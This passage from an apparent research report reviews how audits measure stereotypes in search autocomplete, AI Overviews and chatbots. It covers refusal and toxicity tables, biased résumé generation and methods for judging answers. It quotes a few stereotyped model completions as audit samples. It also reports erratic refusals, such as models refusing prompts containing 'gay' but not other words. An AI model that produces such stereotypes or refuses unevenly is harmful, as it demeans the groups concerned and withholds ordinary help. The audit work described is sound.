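All of these experiments tested pictures or written descriptions, and the stereotypes concerned gender, age or race. They are only indirect evidence of how a search suggestion such as "are Jews evil" affects someone who reads it. People who see a page of pictures move their own estimate towards the proportion shown, whereas a suggestion is a claim or question that they can reject, ignore or fail to notice while typing.

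An autocomplete suggestion may affect even someone who rejects it, because it implies that other people ask the same thing. A reader who doesn't believe that Jews are evil might come to think that many others do. In the interviews published by Information Matters, participants expected companies to remove hate speech and misinformation from autocomplete, and to moderate search more strictly than social media. People with that expectation may take a hostile suggestion more seriously than the same words in a stranger's post, but the interviews did not test this.

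Suggestions can also change what people do without changing any belief. If someone meant to type "are Jews a race" but clicks on "are Jews evil" out of curiosity, they will see different web pages. An experiment on autocomplete should therefore measure at least whether people believe the stereotype, how common they think it is, and what they search for next. Researchers could use a browser add-on to hide certain suggestions from a random half of the participants, which avoids the ethical problem of showing people insults they would not otherwise have seen.

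The size of the effects for religion is hard to predict from the experiments on gender. Almost everyone knows both women and men, but many people know no Muslims or Sikhs, so they have less experience to set against what a search engine shows them. This could make the effects larger, as it may have done for the unfamiliar trades. But people with strong views about a religion may not change them because of a few words in a search box. The correlation between anti-Muslim searches and hate crimes doesn't answer this question, because it concerns what people typed, not how they reacted to what they saw.

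## Can the method be used when the search engine writes the answer itself?

A version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes the AI Overviews above Google's ordinary links, using web pages and linking to its sources. Google's AI Mode turns the whole search into a conversation, and Microsoft's Bing has similar features. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* reports that 75% of American teens and tweens use AI answers in search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a field experiment in which the overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies.

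Written answers are harder to audit than lists. There is no ranking to compare across groups, the wording can change from one run to the next, and sometimes no answer appears at all. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries from the United States in March and April 2026, and 13.7% produced an overview. The rate was 64.7% for questions and 73.4% for questions beginning with "why", so templates like "why are [group] so" belong to a type of query that usually produces one. But more than half of the queries were about sport, and the rate for political queries was 7.5%. Nobody has published the rate for questions about religious groups. If no overview appears for "why are Muslims so strict", Google may have blocked it or judged that it would add nothing. Auditors had the same difficulty interpreting empty suggestion boxes.

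### Autocomplete templates for language models

In 2024 Leidinger and Rogers applied the autocomplete method directly to language models, because search engines were starting to use them. They inserted the names of 171 groups into 12 templates, such as "why do [group]" and "how should [group]", and sent the resulting prompts to seven models that anyone can download. Each model gave one response per prompt, of at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words), so the outputs were closer to search suggestions than to full answers.

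Software scored the responses on four measures. Refusal is the share of prompts that the model declined to complete. Toxicity covers hateful or abusive text, including implied insults. Sentiment is how positive the wording is overall, and regard is how positively the text portrays the group. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Refusals | Toxic responses | Sentiment | Regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
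| Llama 2 | 72% | 1 | 91 | 29 |
| Mistral | 62% | 6 | 83 | 22 |
| Qwen1.5 | 40% | 1 | 89 | 31 |
| Zephyr | 18% | 6 | 85 | 27 |
| Sailor | 8% | 12 | 88 | 36 |
| Starling | 7% | 0 | 91 | 41 |
| Falcon | 0% | 162 | 48 | 12 |

Falcon produced 86% of the toxic responses. Starling rarely refused and produced none, so a model doesn't have to refuse often to avoid insults. But these measures can miss flattering stereotypes. In a later test, Llama 2 completed "Why are Asian people" with "so good at math?".

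Refusal was difficult to measure. The figures in the table count responses that open with a phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry". A second program, which classified responses by meaning, put Falcon's refusal rate at 29% instead of zero. When the researchers added a standing safety instruction, the two methods gave 99% and 51% for Llama 2. Measurement is difficult partly because some responses both answer and refuse. Falcon completed "Why do Black fathers" with "not spend enough time with their children?" and then added a standard disclaimer, so counting the response as a refusal would hide the stereotype.

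The results also depended on how the researchers delivered the prompt. Chat models take text in a set format that separates the user's words from the model's. Without that format, Starling's toxic responses rose from 0 to 155 and Llama 2's from 1 to 136. The safety instruction didn't reliably reduce toxic responses, and it raised Sailor's count from 12 to 60.

Search engines moderate religion heavily, but these models refused prompts about religion less often than prompts about any other category. They produced no toxic responses about Jews, and three of the models often refused prompts about Jews. Their responses about Muslims, Mormons and atheists were less positive than those about Christians and Buddhists. Each group had only 12 prompts with one response each, so small differences between groups could be due to chance.

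Leidinger and Rogers argue that developers were repeating the history of search engines, which had patched suggestions such as "are Jews evil" after an outcry. They say safety training concentrated on things that could get a company into trouble, such as toxic text, help with crimes and unqualified medical advice, and neglected everyday stereotypes. The word "gay" set off refusals in several models, they note, while "bisexual" and "asexual" rarely did. This unevenness fits their argument but doesn't prove it, because the researchers couldn't see the training data and a model may learn to refuse after certain words without anyone intending it.

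### Résumés written by ChatGPT

Guilbeault and colleagues ran a test closer to the old résumé studies. In June 2024 they had GPT-4o mini, a model behind ChatGPT, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most prompts included one of 32 names, half female and half male, which the researchers had matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age each name suggests. Running each combination of name and occupation 20 times produced 34,560 of the résumés.

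The model made applicants with female names 1.6 years younger on average than those with male names. The women had also graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. Only the name varied within each occupation, so the name must have caused these differences. When the model picked the applicant's gender itself, the men were 1.3 years older than the women.

The researchers then asked the model to score every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men slightly more than women, by 0.04 points per year, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Young women scored higher than young men. This part of the study is weaker evidence of bias because the résumés differed in more than the name. The model may have written stronger résumés for older men and then scored them accurately. A better test would score the same résumé under a female and a male name.

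Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the figures are a record of 2024 and not a guide to current products.

### Few audits of AI search answers

No published audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have systematically tested AI Overviews, AI Mode or Bing's answers for stereotypes about gender, age or religion. Researchers have mostly studied the answers' accuracy and sources. For example, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) checked the quality and consistency of answers to 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) looks for AI-generated text among the pages these answers cite.

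The closest study, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), tested ChatGPT with and without web search on 198 questions from BBQ, a standard set of multiple-choice questions about social bias. In many of them, the right answer is that there is too little information to tell which person did something. In the chat window, turning on web search lowered accuracy from 79% to 76% and raised the share of questions on which three identical runs disagreed from 15% to 21%.

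The study provides little evidence about particular stereotypes, because it had only 18 questions for each type of bias and its accuracy score doesn't distinguish stereotyped wrong answers from other wrong answers. It does show that refusals can be erratic. Only four questions produced a refusal, all of them about age, religion or race, and three of the four did so in only one of three runs.

Otherwise, the evidence consists of individual cases. In the best known, from August 2026, AI Overviews gave safety warnings about being alone with an African or a Muslim. According to Drecksler, in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*, the same query about a British person returned advice to offer tea and mention the weather. Google said the word "alone" had set off a safety flag. After reporters contacted the company, queries about nationalities returned neutral answers, but one about a person from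 Virginia Beach still produced the warning. That result partly supports Google's explanation, since people from Virginia Beach are not an obvious target of prejudice. But the query about the British person also contained "alone", so the word can't be the whole explanation. Testing this properly would take repeated runs for many groups, with and without the word.

Euronews (2026) reports that the French outlet Next tried similar prompts on three chatbots. All three described Romani people as dangerous, but ChatGPT and Claude did so only when the prompt was a question, while Gemini responded directly to the bare statement. An auditor who had used only the bare statement would have missed the stereotype in ChatGPT and Claude.

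### Matched prompts and a fair baseline

Recent tests of chatbots show that matched prompts still work when the output is prose. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, 2026) had a simulated user ask 20 models for advice about converting from one religion to another, and then in the opposite direction. On average, the models' advice favoured joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and discouraged leaving them. It was least favourable to atheists, agnostics and Jehovah's Witnesses.

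The baseline here is symmetry, which doesn't require official statistics but is open to dispute. A person who leaves one religion may lose their family, while someone who leaves another loses very little, and good advice would reflect that.

Auditors can also ask for answers in a form they can count. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) describes an audit of negotiation advice that sent 80,000 queries to four models, varying the candidates' gender but not their qualifications. The models had to rank 25 employment terms by priority, so the auditor could compare the rankings. Few people looking for advice would ask for such a ranking, though, so the results may differ from what they would normally read.

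Leaving a group out is harder to detect in prose than in pictures. A study by Wingate and colleagues, summarised in *JaleesBench* (2026), used people's expectations as the baseline. Across 150 everyday ethical questions, on subjects such as grief and honesty, 27 models mentioned religion less often than survey respondents expected. Even for chatbots, the literature on religion is still "scant" (*When Personalization Becomes Bias*, 2026).

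### Does the answer accept the stereotype?

An answer to "why are old people so selfish" can accept the stereotype or dispute it, so auditors need to record which it does. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) gives 1 point to a response that clearly rejects the stereotype in the question and 0 to one that accepts or ignores it. This scoring works only if the premise really is a stereotype. For example, "why do women live longer than men" has a true premise, and an answer that rejected it would be wrong.

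Suppose an auditor asks a search engine 20 times why old people are so selfish, and 20 times why young people are. The answers reject the stereotype 12 times for old people and 18 times for young people. If the search engine treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would still appear about 6% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts). More runs would show whether the difference is real for this question, but not whether it holds for other wordings. *Lost in Translation* (2026) rewords its test items and uses the resulting change in bias scores as a measure of noise. A difference between two groups should be larger than the difference that rewording alone produces.

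Reading thousands of answers takes so long that researchers often use another language model to judge them. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) compared harm ratings from 23 models with those from 247 people in Britain. On a five-point scale, the models rated stereotypes involving age or religion as less harmful than the people did, and those involving gender as slightly more harmful. The gaps were at most about 0.3 points, but they were similar for models from different companies, so adding a second model would not correct them. An audit that relied on such models could understate how harmful people find stereotypes about Muslims or old people.

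### Stereotypes that no single answer contains

Le Jeune and colleagues also looked for stereotypes that appear only across many texts. They had the 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion, and the researchers recorded which other traits the model added. They measured each link by its lift:

lift = share of characters with trait B when the prompt specifies trait A ÷ share of all characters with trait B

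If 2% of all characters work in finance but 5% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 2.5. The researchers kept statistically significant links with a lift of at least 2, then had people rate how harmful each one was. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful links. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters to finance, and the link between administrative support jobs and women appeared in all ten languages. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 99.7% on BBQ, so a nearly perfect score on multiple-choice questions doesn't rule out stereotypes in free text.

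This is the written equivalent of counting the women in pictures of nurses. It would suit queries that ask for examples, such as "describe a typical engineer", better than factual questions, where the search engine has to follow its sources and can invent less.

### The sources or the model?

When an AI Overview contains a stereotype, it may come from the web pages or from the model. In July 2026 people noticed that Google gave different answers to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a black doctor. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports that Google blamed the websites it had used. This resembles Google's old defence that its results reflect the web, but the argument is weaker here because Google's own software chose the pages and wrote the answer.

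Auditors can check part of the defence by reading the cited pages. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each one with its sources. About 7% of the claims did not appear in the cited text the researchers could retrieve, and another 4% conflicted with it. An auditor could do the same for demeaning claims about a group. If no cited page contains the claim, the model probably added it. If one does, the auditor would need to ask why Google chose that page. Checking the ordinary results wouldn't explain that choice, because nearly 30% of the websites cited in the overviews did not appear on the first page of links.

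Researchers who build their own system can also change the sources. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) compares models' answers with and without a collection of stereotyped documents. On questions that gave too little information to answer, GPT-3.5's bias score for nationality rose from 17.8 to 24.1 with the documents, although they did not cover nationality. Its score for sexual orientation hardly changed. The models tested are old, but the design would work with new ones. Outsiders can't change the pages Google uses, so for AI Overviews they can only compare the answers with the sources Google shows.
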